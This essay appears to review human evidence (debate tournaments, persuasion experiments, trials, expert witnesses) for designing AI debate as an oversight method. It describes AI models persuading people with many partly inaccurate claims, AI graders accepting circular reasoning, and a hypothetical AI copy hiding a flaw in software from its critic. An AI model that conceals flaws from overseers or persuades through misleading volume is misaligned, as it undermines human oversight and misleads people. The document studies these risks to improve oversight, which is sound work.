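Wason's puzzle meets these conditions. One student can ask what would happen if there were an A behind the 7, and the others can see the answer without trusting him. Many questions about policy, taste or what is likely to happen don't meet them. On these judgmental tasks, groups tend to settle on the view most members started with, or a more extreme version of it, and a lone member who is right is much less likely to persuade the others.

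The judge in a debate, whether AI or human, is in the same position as the members who are wrong. She needn't be able to find the right answer if she can recognise it once a debater demonstrates it. An obfuscated argument fails to meet the last condition, because the honest debater can't show where the flaw is. Debaters may also turn a judgmental question into a demonstrable one by breaking it into smaller claims, as they do with a count of primes in the halving game.

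Students discussing Wason's puzzle, however, had no reason to keep defending the wrong cards. A debater rewarded for defending them would probably still struggle, because the 4 cannot break the rule whatever he says. He could defend a wrong answer far more easily on a question of judgment. The group experiments therefore support debate most strongly for questions whose answers can be demonstrated briefly.

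### AI models as judges of reasoning

AI models may not share the human strengths that Mercier and Sperber describe. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), Sun, Yeo and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, are as good at evaluating reasoning as at producing it. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the final answer, so a grader who checked only the answer would miss the flaws. They removed a fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the solution with a circular argument.

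Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. But the share of damaged solutions they marked as flawed ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. When the answer was also wrong, each model caught at least 97.4% of the solutions.

In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution stated that a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" required 20 trucks, because no other number would fit the collection. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with showing that the trucks plus twice as many cars make 60, although that equation does not appear in the solution.

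Sun and colleagues argue that the right answer was biasing the graders. To test this, they took solutions that had fooled four open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and change. They replaced each model's internal representation of the correct answer with that of an answer one higher and left the reasoning unchanged. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped.

They also tested 195 people on easier problems. These participants solved 80.8% correctly and caught 74.5% of the damaged solutions. The gap is much smaller than it was for most of the models, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the models also faced harder problems, on which they graded worse. People were close to guessing when a step was missing. They graded faster than they solved but no more accurately, whereas a simple reading of the argumentative theory might suggest that they would grade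 better. Trouche and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because it compares how people treat their own arguments and other people's, not how well they grade and solve.

If a debate judge already knows the right answer, going easy on arguments for it won't change the verdict, but training will reward the debater for bad reasoning. If the judge is confident in a wrong answer, going easy on arguments for that answer could lead it to accept a bad case for the wrong side. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they test questions on which a model has no answer of its own to compare with. Their graders also worked alone. A critic who asked where the solution about Jeff's trucks got the number 20 would have given GPT-6 Astra a specific claim to check, and its verdict would have depended on whether it went back to look.

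## Competitive debaters and trained persuaders

Unlike the students who discussed Wason's puzzle, competitive debaters can't change their position whenever they like, because organisers assign them a side and judges reward them for arguing it well. Oversight researchers have hired debaters for experiments because they are practised at this. But tournament results are poor evidence about whether the truth tends to win, because of the steps organisers take to make the contest fair.

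### How a tournament works

The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), one of the main international student competitions, uses the British Parliamentary format. Each debate has four teams of two, with two teams arguing for the motion (the statement under debate) and two against it. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), teams learn the motion and their side 15 minutes before the debate starts. During that time, partners may talk only to each other and can't go online. Each of the eight speakers then has seven minutes, and opponents may ask to interrupt with a short question or comment. The judges rank the four teams from first to fourth.

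The World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) asks judges to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter", someone who reads the news, has no specialist knowledge and hasn't made up their mind about the motion. It tells them to ignore their own opinions and expertise, and to rely on what the debaters said unless it contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) use the same imaginary voter, and their *Judge Training* also tells judges to set aside their personal opinion of the motion.

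The imaginary voter doesn't fall for fallacies or deception either, so a judge can't reward an irrational speech on the grounds that it would have fooled most people.

These rules stop teams from losing because a judge disagrees with their side. They also mean that a doctor judging a debate about medicine should accept a plausible falsehood if no opponent challenges it. A judge in an AI debate should instead use everything she knows, because her job is to find the right answer, not just to decide who argued better as a tournament judge does.

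### Motions that either side can win

Organisers try to choose motions that are "equally winnable" for both sides, so students don't debate questions that a calculation can settle, such as whether 91 is prime. At recent tournaments, they have debated whether to break up large technology companies and whether states should fund geoengineering instead of trying to limit climate change.

This selection hides any advantage in arguing for the true side. Suppose the organisers consider 100 topics, and on 80 of them the side with the better evidence would beat an equally skilled opponent three times out of four. If they reject those 80 and use the other 20, each side will win about half the debates. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that better evidence doesn't help, because the organisers had rejected every topic where it does.

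WUDC also warns that a motion may be balanced when novices debate it but favour one side when experienced debaters do, or the other way round. So people who set motions for debaters of mixed ability have noticed that a side's advantage can change as both sides improve, even when the two sides are equally skilled. WUDC doesn't say whether the advantage tends to shift towards the side that is right, and on most motions nobody could check.

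In American Parliamentary debate, the proposing team can choose its own motion and prepare it in advance, as long as the motion isn't too obviously true to oppose. *Speculations on improving debating*, a blog post by an experienced debater, reports that many teams choose motions close to that limit, yet the opposing team wins most of the time. If so, these proposing teams usually lose despite defending the true side and having prepared for it. However, this is one debater's impression and not a count, and judges may expect more from a team that picked an easy motion.

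Judges of the same debate can also disagree. Four teams can finish in 24 different orders, so three judges who ranked them at random would all agree only once in 576 debates. Real panels surely do much better, but WUDC gives no figures. It does tell the chair what to do when the judges' rankings have nothing in common, which it calls "chaos". This often happens because the judges understood one argument differently. They have 15 minutes to discuss it, and if they still disagree, they vote.

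### Speaking too fast to answer

In some American formats, debaters practise "spreading" (from "speed" and "reading"), which means reading out prepared arguments at 300 words a minute or more, about twice the speed of ordinary conversation. By convention, an argument that the other side doesn't answer usually counts as conceded.

Suppose an argument and its reply each take 60 words. In an eight-minute speech at 150 words a minute, a debater can make 20 arguments. At 300 words a minute, the debater can make 40, and an opponent who speaks at normal speed will leave 20 unanswered. Any of those could decide the debate, even if it would have been easy to refute. The opponent can keep up by speaking just as fast, but then the judge has 40 arguments and 40 replies to follow.

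This tactic differs from an obfuscated argument because the opponent may know exactly what is wrong but run out of time to respond. WUDC discourages it. Judges should give no credit for the number of arguments in itself, and they can't find an argument persuasive if it was delivered too fast to understand. These rules do less about a speech that is just slow enough to follow but too fast to check.

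In a written AI debate, length has the same effect as speed, and a word limit is the obvious remedy.

### Coming to believe an assigned side

Because organisers assign sides at random, debating tournaments are a good place to study how arguing for a position affects the debater's own beliefs. In experiments at four international tournaments between 2019 and 2021, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022, *Self-Persuasion*) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries to find out whether they came to believe the side they had to defend.

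The debaters answered questions after their 15 minutes of preparation and again after the debate, before they heard the result. For one motion, regretting the EU's freedom of movement, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area did their country more harm than good. A high percentage would have helped the proposition's case. Debaters also estimated how likely proposition teams were to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Asking about other rooms kept debaters' views of their own talent out of the answer. They could win money for accurate answers.

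Schwardmann and colleagues found that after debaters had prepared for 15 minutes, there was a gap of about 7 percentage points between the two sides' beliefs about the facts, and about 6 points between their confidence that the proposition would win elsewhere. These gaps are modest, around a fifth of the size typically found in laboratory studies of bias, but there was no gap in factual beliefs before the debaters knew their sides.

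The hour of debate that followed didn't bring the two sides together. The gap on facts went from 7.2 points to 5.1, and the gap in confidence, which the researchers measured after debates only at the two online tournaments, went from 6.9 to 7.9. Both changes could have been due to chance. The debaters had listened, since they could think of more arguments for the other side than before (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). At the online tournaments, most of the gap on facts remained the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference.

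Differences between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters shrank during the debates, from 4.6 points to 1.4 on factual questions. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this happened because many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so the debate didn't reinforce their views. Exchanging arguments can apparently reduce disagreement when people aren't defending their own side.

The tournament judges, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual questions at the online events. Their average beliefs fell between those of the two sides, and they were slightly more accurate than the debaters. They also predicted that debaters would lean towards their assigned sides, but overestimated how much. Since the judges were experienced debaters themselves, the bias seems to persist in a community that knows about it.

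Law students show the same bias in moot courts, where they argue appeals for practice. For *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) surveyed students who had competed at four American law schools. An overwhelming majority thought the legal merits favoured the side they had been assigned. The students had put in a median of more than 30 hours, which gave them time to convince themselves.

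Arguing an assigned side can quickly bias a person's judgement of the case. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students argue a real insider-trading case in groups of three, with a lawyer for each side and a judge. Most groups got their roles in class and held a ten-minute argument soon afterwards. More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win in the Supreme Court, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had argued against it. The share among students playing judges was in between. Reminding some of the advocates to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

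It isn't clear whether believing your own side makes you more persuasive. Eigen and Listokin found that writing instructors judged their overconfident students to be worse advocates. In the tournaments, debaters whose earlier beliefs matched their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the evidence was weak.

If AI debaters behaved the same way, it would be a mistake to wait for them to agree, or to treat their opinion afterwards about who was right as impartial. But students are poor evidence about whether training affects models similarly.

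### Does school debate teach one-sided thinking?

In October 2019 the philosopher Jonathan Ellis and the law student Francesca Hovagimian criticised school and college debate in the New York Times as "an exercise not in deliberation but in reasoning with an agenda". Debaters start with a conclusion and look for arguments to support it, and never have to ask what they should believe. Ellis and Hovagimian thought this contributed to a political culture in which people argue to win. They preferred the Ethics Bowl, a competition in which students reach their own conclusions about a moral problem and defend them.

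Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, replied that debaters also have to argue the other side in later rounds, so they learn that most arguments have weaknesses. It added that Ellis and Hovagimian had named politicians who used to debate but hadn't shown that they reason any worse than other politicians. Debaters who defend the activity often say that arguing for views they disliked made them less sure of their own.

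The reply about switching sides works best for formats that keep one topic for a whole season. In British Parliamentary tournaments every round has a new motion, so a debater usually argues only one side of each. The tournament surveys still offer the defenders some support. The gap on factual questions was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and about 4 among more experienced ones. Practice may have narrowed it, or people who resist the bias may stay in debating longer. Experience made no difference to the gap in confidence.

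*Speculations on improving debating* accepts much of the criticism of debating. Its author recalls several occasions when a quick, plausible reply dispelled a doubt but later turned out to be wrong. The post argues that debaters can find flaws in almost anything and that hardly anyone checks the facts after a debate. That skill does also help debaters notice bad arguments.

### A machine against a champion

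In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater system debated Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion and world finalist, in front of a live audience. The system argued that governments should subsidise preschool, and Natarajan opposed it.

| Audience opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| For subsidies (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% |
| Against subsidies (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% |

Natarajan won because he moved more of the audience to his side, which was how the debate was scored. This scoring favors the side that starts out less popular, since Project Debater could have gained at most 21 points and Natarajan 87. But Project Debater actually lost 17 points. Natarajan had given the audience less information but used it better, and they still said, by 58% to 20%, that Project Debater had done more to enrich their knowledge.

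### More words, more persuasion

Seven years later the result was reversed, with AI more persuasive than expert humans, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

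Each member of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public. The AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

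Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap both by helping debaters and by restricting AI. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written at any point. They also made an AI write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

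| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | about 10 |
| AI with no such limits | 294 | under 1 | about 13 to 14 |

Coaching may have helped a little, although the improvement could have been chance. Limiting the AI removed its whole advantage over the coached debaters.

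The likely explanation is the amount of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how far they moved people. But the coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI even though they seem to have made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, in shorter conversations, so something besides the number of claims must have helped them.

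This is the spreading tactic again, without the fast talking. WUDC tells its judges to give no credit for the number of arguments, but ordinary readers seem to give it a lot of weight. The task was therefore also unfamiliar to the debaters, who had trained to beat an opponent in front of a judge who follows WUDC's rules and here had to persuade the person they were talking to.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. Most of the effect had gone when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, so a judge who rules as soon as she finishes reading does so when the effect is strongest. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from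 7.3 to a level too small to detect.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, tested what makes a model more persuasive by assigning prompts at random and comparing models with and without extra training for persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model pushed to produce as many facts as possible may run short of accurate ones, so this need not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. Either way, a developer who rewards a model for persuading people could make it less truthful without ever rewarding it for lying.

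### When nobody answers back

A persuader with no expert opponent is in the position of a consultant. The people in these experiments could argue back, but they had no expert to tell them which of the 37 claims were false. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the dangers of consultancy than about debate. Because the conversations were about government policy, the experiments also can't show how often people ended up with a wrong answer.

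In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did give the AI an opponent. They entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and had five people rate each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21. It generally scored higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but no higher for evidence or for how convincing it was. The two studies used different models and audiences, so comparing them doesn't establish that an opponent cancels the advantage AI has in one-to-one persuasion.

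Whether an opponent can answer 37 claims depends partly on the rules. An opposing AI can write as fast as the first, so it can answer every claim, but the judge then has to read twice as much. If the opponent refutes one claim and the judge crosses off only that one, the other 36 still count.

A stricter rule would make a debater lose if the opponent can show that any of its claims is false. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being false in a way the opponent can prove. A debater who makes 12 claims then has a 46% chance of losing, and one who makes 37 has an 85% chance. Both sides therefore have a reason to make only claims they can defend. The rule would sometimes punish an honest debater for an error that doesn't affect the answer, so a developer might apply it only to claims that the debater says its case depends on.

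## Courts and the effect of good lawyers

Lawyers, like tournament debaters, argue for a side they didn't choose on the merits. But unlike tournaments, courts don't select questions that either side can win, and the judge or jury has to work out what happened. Some courts assign defence lawyers by rota, so researchers can compare similar defendants who got different lawyers.

### Two ways to run a trial

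In adversarial systems, such as those of England and the United States, the parties' lawyers look for evidence, choose and question their own witnesses, and cross-examine the other side's. The encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* describes the tribunal as relatively passive and ideally made up of a judge and a jury. The judge rules on the law and on what the jury may hear, and the jury decides the facts.

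In inquisitorial systems, such as those of Germany and France, officials lead the inquiry. A judge typically works from a file of evidence, decides which witnesses to hear and asks most of the questions. Lawyers can suggest witnesses, comment on the evidence and argue about the law, but they have less control over what the court learns.

The labels "adversarial" and "inquisitorial" exaggerate the difference between American and continental European courts. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) attribute the difference to what the parties do before trial, how each side gets evidence from the other, how involved the judge is and how the court examines witnesses. They reject the idea that continental courts are set apart by an inquisitorial way of gathering facts. AI debate is close to the adversarial extreme, because the debaters choose most of what the judge reads.

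### When chance picks the lawyer

Famous lawyers may win often because clients with strong cases hire them. Measuring what a lawyer adds requires assigning lawyers without regard to the case.

In April 1993, a clerk in Philadelphia began logging murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer and sending every fifth one to the public defender's office. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) followed 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

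Many defendants later changed lawyers, often because the public defender had a conflict of interest. At arraignment, 59% of those assigned a public defender still had one, and 16% of those assigned a private lawyer had switched to one. The assignment therefore changed the type of lawyer for about 44 defendants in 100. Among those assigned private lawyers, 26.2% got life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those assigned public defenders. Dividing this gap of 6.7 points by 0.44 gives the estimated effect for defendants whose type of lawyer depended on the rota, which is that having a public defender lowered their chance of a life sentence by about 15 points.

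After adjusting for differences between defendants, Anderson and Heaton estimate that having a public defender cut the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points, or 62%, and the expected time in prison by 2.6 years, or 24%. They also report a 19% drop in murder convictions, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The drop was 11 points with the adjustments but only 5 without them, and the smaller drop could easily have been chance. Even the 11-point drop is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Public defenders made no clear difference to whether clients were found guilty of at least one charge, as about 80% of both groups were.

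Much of the advantage probably came from bargaining. Public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, perhaps to lesser charges that avoided a life sentence. Preparation mattered too. Public defenders were salaried and worked in pairs, with investigators to help them. An appointed lawyer got a flat $2,000 for preparing for a murder trial and the first half-day in court. Lawyers spent a median of 436 hours on federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but didn't. For that many hours, Philadelphia's flat fee would have come to less than $5 an hour. So the study measures resources and judgement about when to settle at least as much as skill at arguing.

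*The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) compared lawyers in the public defender's office of Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The office assigned felony cases to its lawyers at random. Across 76 lawyers and 11,866 cases, clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than clients of one at the 10th, and their expected sentences were 1.2 months shorter. In a follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (2008), Abrams and Yoon could explain twice as much of the variation in sentences when they added the lawyer's identity to facts about the case and the defendant.

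Some lawyers in a ranking like this will look good through luck, because each had only about 156 cases. Clients of lawyers with ten years in the office got sentences 17% shorter than clients of lawyers in their first year there, and luck is a less likely explanation for that difference. The law school a lawyer attended made no detectable difference.

Newer studies find that the choice of lawyer affects the outcome, but they differ on what makes a lawyer good. Shem-Tov, in *Make or Buy?*, compared co-defendants in San Francisco and found that public defenders cut the chance of a prison sentence by 22% relative to appointed private lawyers. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied 180 private lawyers in Travis County, Texas, who were assigned minor criminal cases from an alphabetical rota. About 53% of charges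 were dismissed, and having a lawyer at the 90th percentile rather than the 10th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points. The better lawyers had less experience and were less likely to have gone to a top law school. This may not contradict the Las Vegas result, because the Texas lawyers had 21 years of experience on average, so the study mostly compared veterans with each other.

Mikdash and colleagues also suggest that the results came mainly from cases with more legal ambiguity. We would expect this from the Elo formula, in which an extra 100 points raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 64%, but raises a strong favourite's only from 95% to 97%. If AI debate works the same way, a difference in skill will do the most damage on close questions, which are often the ones a judge needs help with.

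### Different verdicts and wrong verdicts

None of these studies can show whether better lawyers made verdicts more accurate, because the researchers had no independent way to know who was guilty. Suppose that 60 of 100 murder defendants are guilty, and that better lawyers reduce convictions from 57 to 46, roughly the larger estimate for Philadelphia.

| Defence | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
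|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker lawyers | 45 | 12 | 73 |
| Better lawyers, who save only the innocent | 45 | 1 | 84 |
| Better lawyers, who save only the guilty | 34 | 12 | 62 |

The conviction rate is the same in the last two rows. Sentences are even harder to assess, because there is no correct number of years to compare them with.

A lawyer effect does put a floor under the error rate, though. If a jury would convict a man of murder when he has one lawyer and acquit him when he has another, one of those verdicts is wrong about what he did. An 11-point gap means that at least 11 defendants in 100 would get different verdicts, so the two kinds of lawyer must average at least 5.5 errors per 100 cases between them. (This counts the acquittal of a guilty person as an error even if the evidence was too thin to convict.)

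Developers could use the same test on AI debate without knowing the right answers. They would keep the question and the judge fixed, swap in a stronger or weaker debater on one side, and count how often the verdict changes. A low count wouldn't prove the verdicts right, since a judge with a consistent blind spot could give the same wrong verdict whoever argued.

In all these studies, the defence lawyer varied and the prosecution stayed the same, so they measure the effect of a skill gap. They are a good reason to match debaters closely in skill, as self-play does. They can't show what happens when both sides improve together.

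### Buying facts in the laboratory

An experimenter who invents a case knows what the evidence really is. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a made-up stabbing case. Zemp knocked his friend Adams to the floor of a tavern, and Adams stabbed him with a piece of glass. The only question was whether Adams had acted in self-defence.

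The students had five chances to buy facts, and each extra fact took more points than the last. Half were partisans, who expected to earn more if their client won. The rest were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable. Each student then chose which facts to pass on.

Partisans investigated harder than neutral students only when they were losing. When a quarter of the facts favoured their client, partisans bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the difference was small enough to be chance. This limits the economists' argument for paying two advocates to investigate, because here the partisans who were ahead investigated no more than the neutral students.

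Partisans also held back almost everything that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues then paired the students' selections to see what a judge would have received:

| Lawyers | Balanced evidence (50–50) | One-sided evidence (25–75) |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 50–50 | 25–75 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 60–40 | 33–67 |

The first number is the share of facts that favoured the weaker side or, in the bottom row, the partisan's client.

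Two partisans made one-sided evidence look more balanced, shifting it from 25–75 to 36–64. This brings the judge closer to the truth if the full set of facts was balanced and the first ones found happened to favour Zemp, but it misleads the judge if the full set really was 25–75. In Kovařík and Carey's model of debate, a similar problem arises when two debaters each show ten parts of a machine and persuade the judge that half the parts are sound when 80% are.

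The bottom row suggests a risk for AI debate. If an honest debater presents the evidence on both sides while its opponent presents only what helps its own case, the judge will see evidence that favours the opponent overall. An honest debater may have to argue as a partisan to keep the balance. Lind and colleagues measured only the evidence that would have reached a judge, not how a judge would have ruled. A sceptical judge might have allowed for the partisans' motives.

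*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek, 2000) compared how well the two procedures revealed hidden facts. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party had any idea of the decisive fact, and the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent also had some idea of it. This makes sense, because an opponent needs some idea of the fact to know what to ask.

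Two copies of one AI model have mostly the same knowledge, which favours the adversarial procedure. But if one copy has spent two weeks writing software and has hidden a flaw in it, that copy can know where the flaw is, while the critic starts without that knowledge. The critic then needs access to the first copy's working records at least as much as it needs skill.

### Experts who drift towards their employer

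Courts rely on expert witnesses when neither judge nor jury can assess the evidence alone, so expert testimony is the part of a trial most like AI oversight. In American courts, each side usually hires its own experts. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that the law generally presumes these experts are impartial, but that patterns in real cases suggest they are not. Lawyers might pick experts who already favor their side, or experts might change their views after being hired, and real cases can't distinguish between these explanations.

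Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used a deception to separate the two explanations. They gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two scales for assessing offenders, then paid 108 of them to score sex offenders' files. A lawyer briefed each one for 15 minutes, claiming to work for either the prosecution or the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that only four participants guessed that there was no case and that everyone had the same main files.

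On a checklist for psychopathy, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the same offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. Murrie and colleagues also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, since any two of them could have faced each other at trial. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, although ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap in that direction less than 3% of the time. The effect was smaller on the other scale, which is more standardised. Not every expert was biased, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

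No verdict was at stake for these experts, and most people in their field try to be objective. Afterwards, they tended to think that other kinds of expert were at risk of bias, rather than their own. Moot-court students similarly come to believe in their assigned side. A rule against lying doesn't prevent this, because a biased expert can be sincere.

Making experts consider alternatives may not help much either. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people who knew how German experts assess testimony, many of them students, to judge an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each supposedly worked for the defence, a party on the prosecution's side or the court. Half had to fill in a table comparing each piece of evidence with every rival explanation, a method from intelligence analysis. The supposed employer had no detectable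 effect on the final ratings, but those working for the defence put more weight on weaknesses in the allegation than those on the prosecution's side did, and the table made no clear difference.

Blinding would be a more direct remedy. A human expert usually knows who is paying, but if an AI judge uses another model to summarise a technical document, for example, the developer can avoid telling that model which debater wants the summary.

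### The quarrel over the adversary system

Marvin Frankel, an American federal judge, argued in *The Search for Truth* (1975) that the adversary system ranks truth too low. Lawyers work to win, and in many cases at least one client wants the facts to stay hidden. The judge, who might care more about the truth, knows less about the case than either lawyer and can do harm by intervening. Frankel proposed requiring lawyers to disclose important facts even when these hurt their clients.

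In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), John Langbein argued that judges should have a larger role. He thought German courts avoid many distortions because judges take the lead in gathering evidence. The court picks the expert, and lawyers don't rehearse witnesses before they testify. A pair of experiments tested whether talking to a partisan lawyer changes what a witness says. About a hundred people watched a film of a fight, talked to a lawyer, and testified a week later. Those who talked to a partisan lawyer gave testimony that leaned towards that lawyer's client, and this affected the judgments of people who heard it. However, less manipulative partisan lawyers often got testimony that hurt their own clients.

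One reply to these critics is that a trial has purposes besides truth. Monroe Freedman, a specialist in legal ethics, defends the adversary system in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* as a protection for individual dignity. He contrasts it with the view of law professors in Havana that a revolutionary lawyer's first job is to find out whether his client is guilty and, if so, to seek the punishment that will best rehabilitate him. A defendant with that kind of lawyer has nobody on his side. Protecting the defendant's dignity is a good reason to keep defence lawyers, but it doesn't apply to AI debate, where the debaters' only purpose is to inform the judge.

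Other defenders do argue that adversarial trials help courts find the truth. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a judge who investigates alone tends to settle on a familiar explanation too early, and that two advocates keep the question open. Thibaut, Walker and Lind found some support for this in a 1972 experiment, where adversarial presentation reduced the influence of expectations people had before hearing the evidence. This would help an AI judge whose first impression was mistaken.

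Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, adds that people in experiments always prefer adversarial procedures, whatever system their own country uses. This tells us little about accuracy, since people may just like having someone speak for them. In a 1988 reply to Langbein, Ronald Allen and colleagues pointed out how hard it is to compare the accuracy of whole legal systems. Countries differ in their laws, their judges and the disputes that reach court, and nobody has a list of the right verdicts.

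Even if Langbein is right about Germany, his remedy is hard to copy in AI oversight. A German judge can run the inquiry because she usually understands the dispute well enough to know what to ask, but developers turn to debate when the judge lacks that understanding.

### Rules that hold advocates back

Adversarial courts forbid some tactics that would help lawyers win. In a process called discovery, each side has to show the other some of its evidence before the trial. The encyclopedia entry *Discovery* lists preventing surprise, or "trial by ambush", as one purpose. A lawyer who produces an unexpected document at trial may win because the opponent had no time to check it. AI debaters can do the same with a new claim in the last speech, so a protocol might forbid new evidence at that point or allow one more reply.

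Rules of evidence limit what the jury hears. The American federal rules admit relevant evidence by default, and most of the other rules are exceptions. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. A judge may exclude relevant evidence, such as gruesome photographs, if the danger that it will mislead or prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Hearsay rules keep out many second-hand reports, partly because the opponent can't cross-examine the person who made the original statement.

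Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, has suggested borrowing from these rules for AI debate. Courts have long dealt with high-stakes arguments, so their exclusions show what tends to mislead human judges. He says developers could train debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could remove such arguments before the judge sees them.

A commenter asked why we should think the rules evolved towards truth, since they may have come to serve other purposes of the legal system, and the people who changed them may have been wrong about which evidence causes mistakes. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated aim, and that most of the exceptions make sense as corrections for the ways people misjudge evidence. He granted that some don't. For example, a client's conversations with a lawyer stay secret to protect that relationship, even when they would settle the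 case, but courts interpret such privileges narrowly.

O'Keefe's reply is persuasive about what the rules are for, but it doesn't answer the commenter's second point. Courts rarely learn which verdicts were wrong, so they have had little chance to find out which exclusions work. Developers would do best to treat the rules as a list of kinds of argument that may mislead a judge, and to test each kind by running the same debates with and without it on questions whose answers they know. The list will also be incomplete, because human lawyers developed their tricks for human jurors.

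The division of labour between judge and jury may be more useful than the list of excluded evidence. In a jury trial, the judge screens out gruesome or misleading evidence before the jury sees it. It is harder for a single judge to hear an argument and then disregard it. An AI mediator could screen arguments for the judge of a debate, but it would need to recognise the misleading ones, and debaters would learn in training to get past it.

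Cross-examination gives the opposing side a chance to expose lies in admitted testimony, but a skilled questioner can also make an honest witness look shifty. Suppose an average lawyer can shake 60% of lying witnesses and 20% of honest ones. Seeing a witness shaken then triples the odds that he is lying. If a brilliant lawyer can shake 90% of liars and 60% of honest witnesses, seeing a witness shaken raises those odds by only half. Courts let the witness's own side question him again, which can undo the effect of a trick question on an honest witness but may also help a liar recover.

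If the questioning doesn't settle the case, the burden of proof decides who wins. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) compared how the two systems handle cases in which the decisive facts never come out. The burden of proof doesn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. Suppose ten defendants are each 80% likely to be guilty, which is not proof beyond reasonable doubt. Acquitting them all produces about eight wrong verdicts, compared with about two if they were all convicted. Courts accept the eight because they think punishing an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

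The burden of proof can also discourage concealment if it falls on the party better placed to know the facts, because that party then loses by staying silent. In AI debate, the rules could require a model that wrote some software to prove that a suspicious function is harmless, instead of requiring the critic to prove that it isn't. A skilled critic could abuse this rule by calling everything suspicious, so the critic would first need to give a reason for the suspicion.

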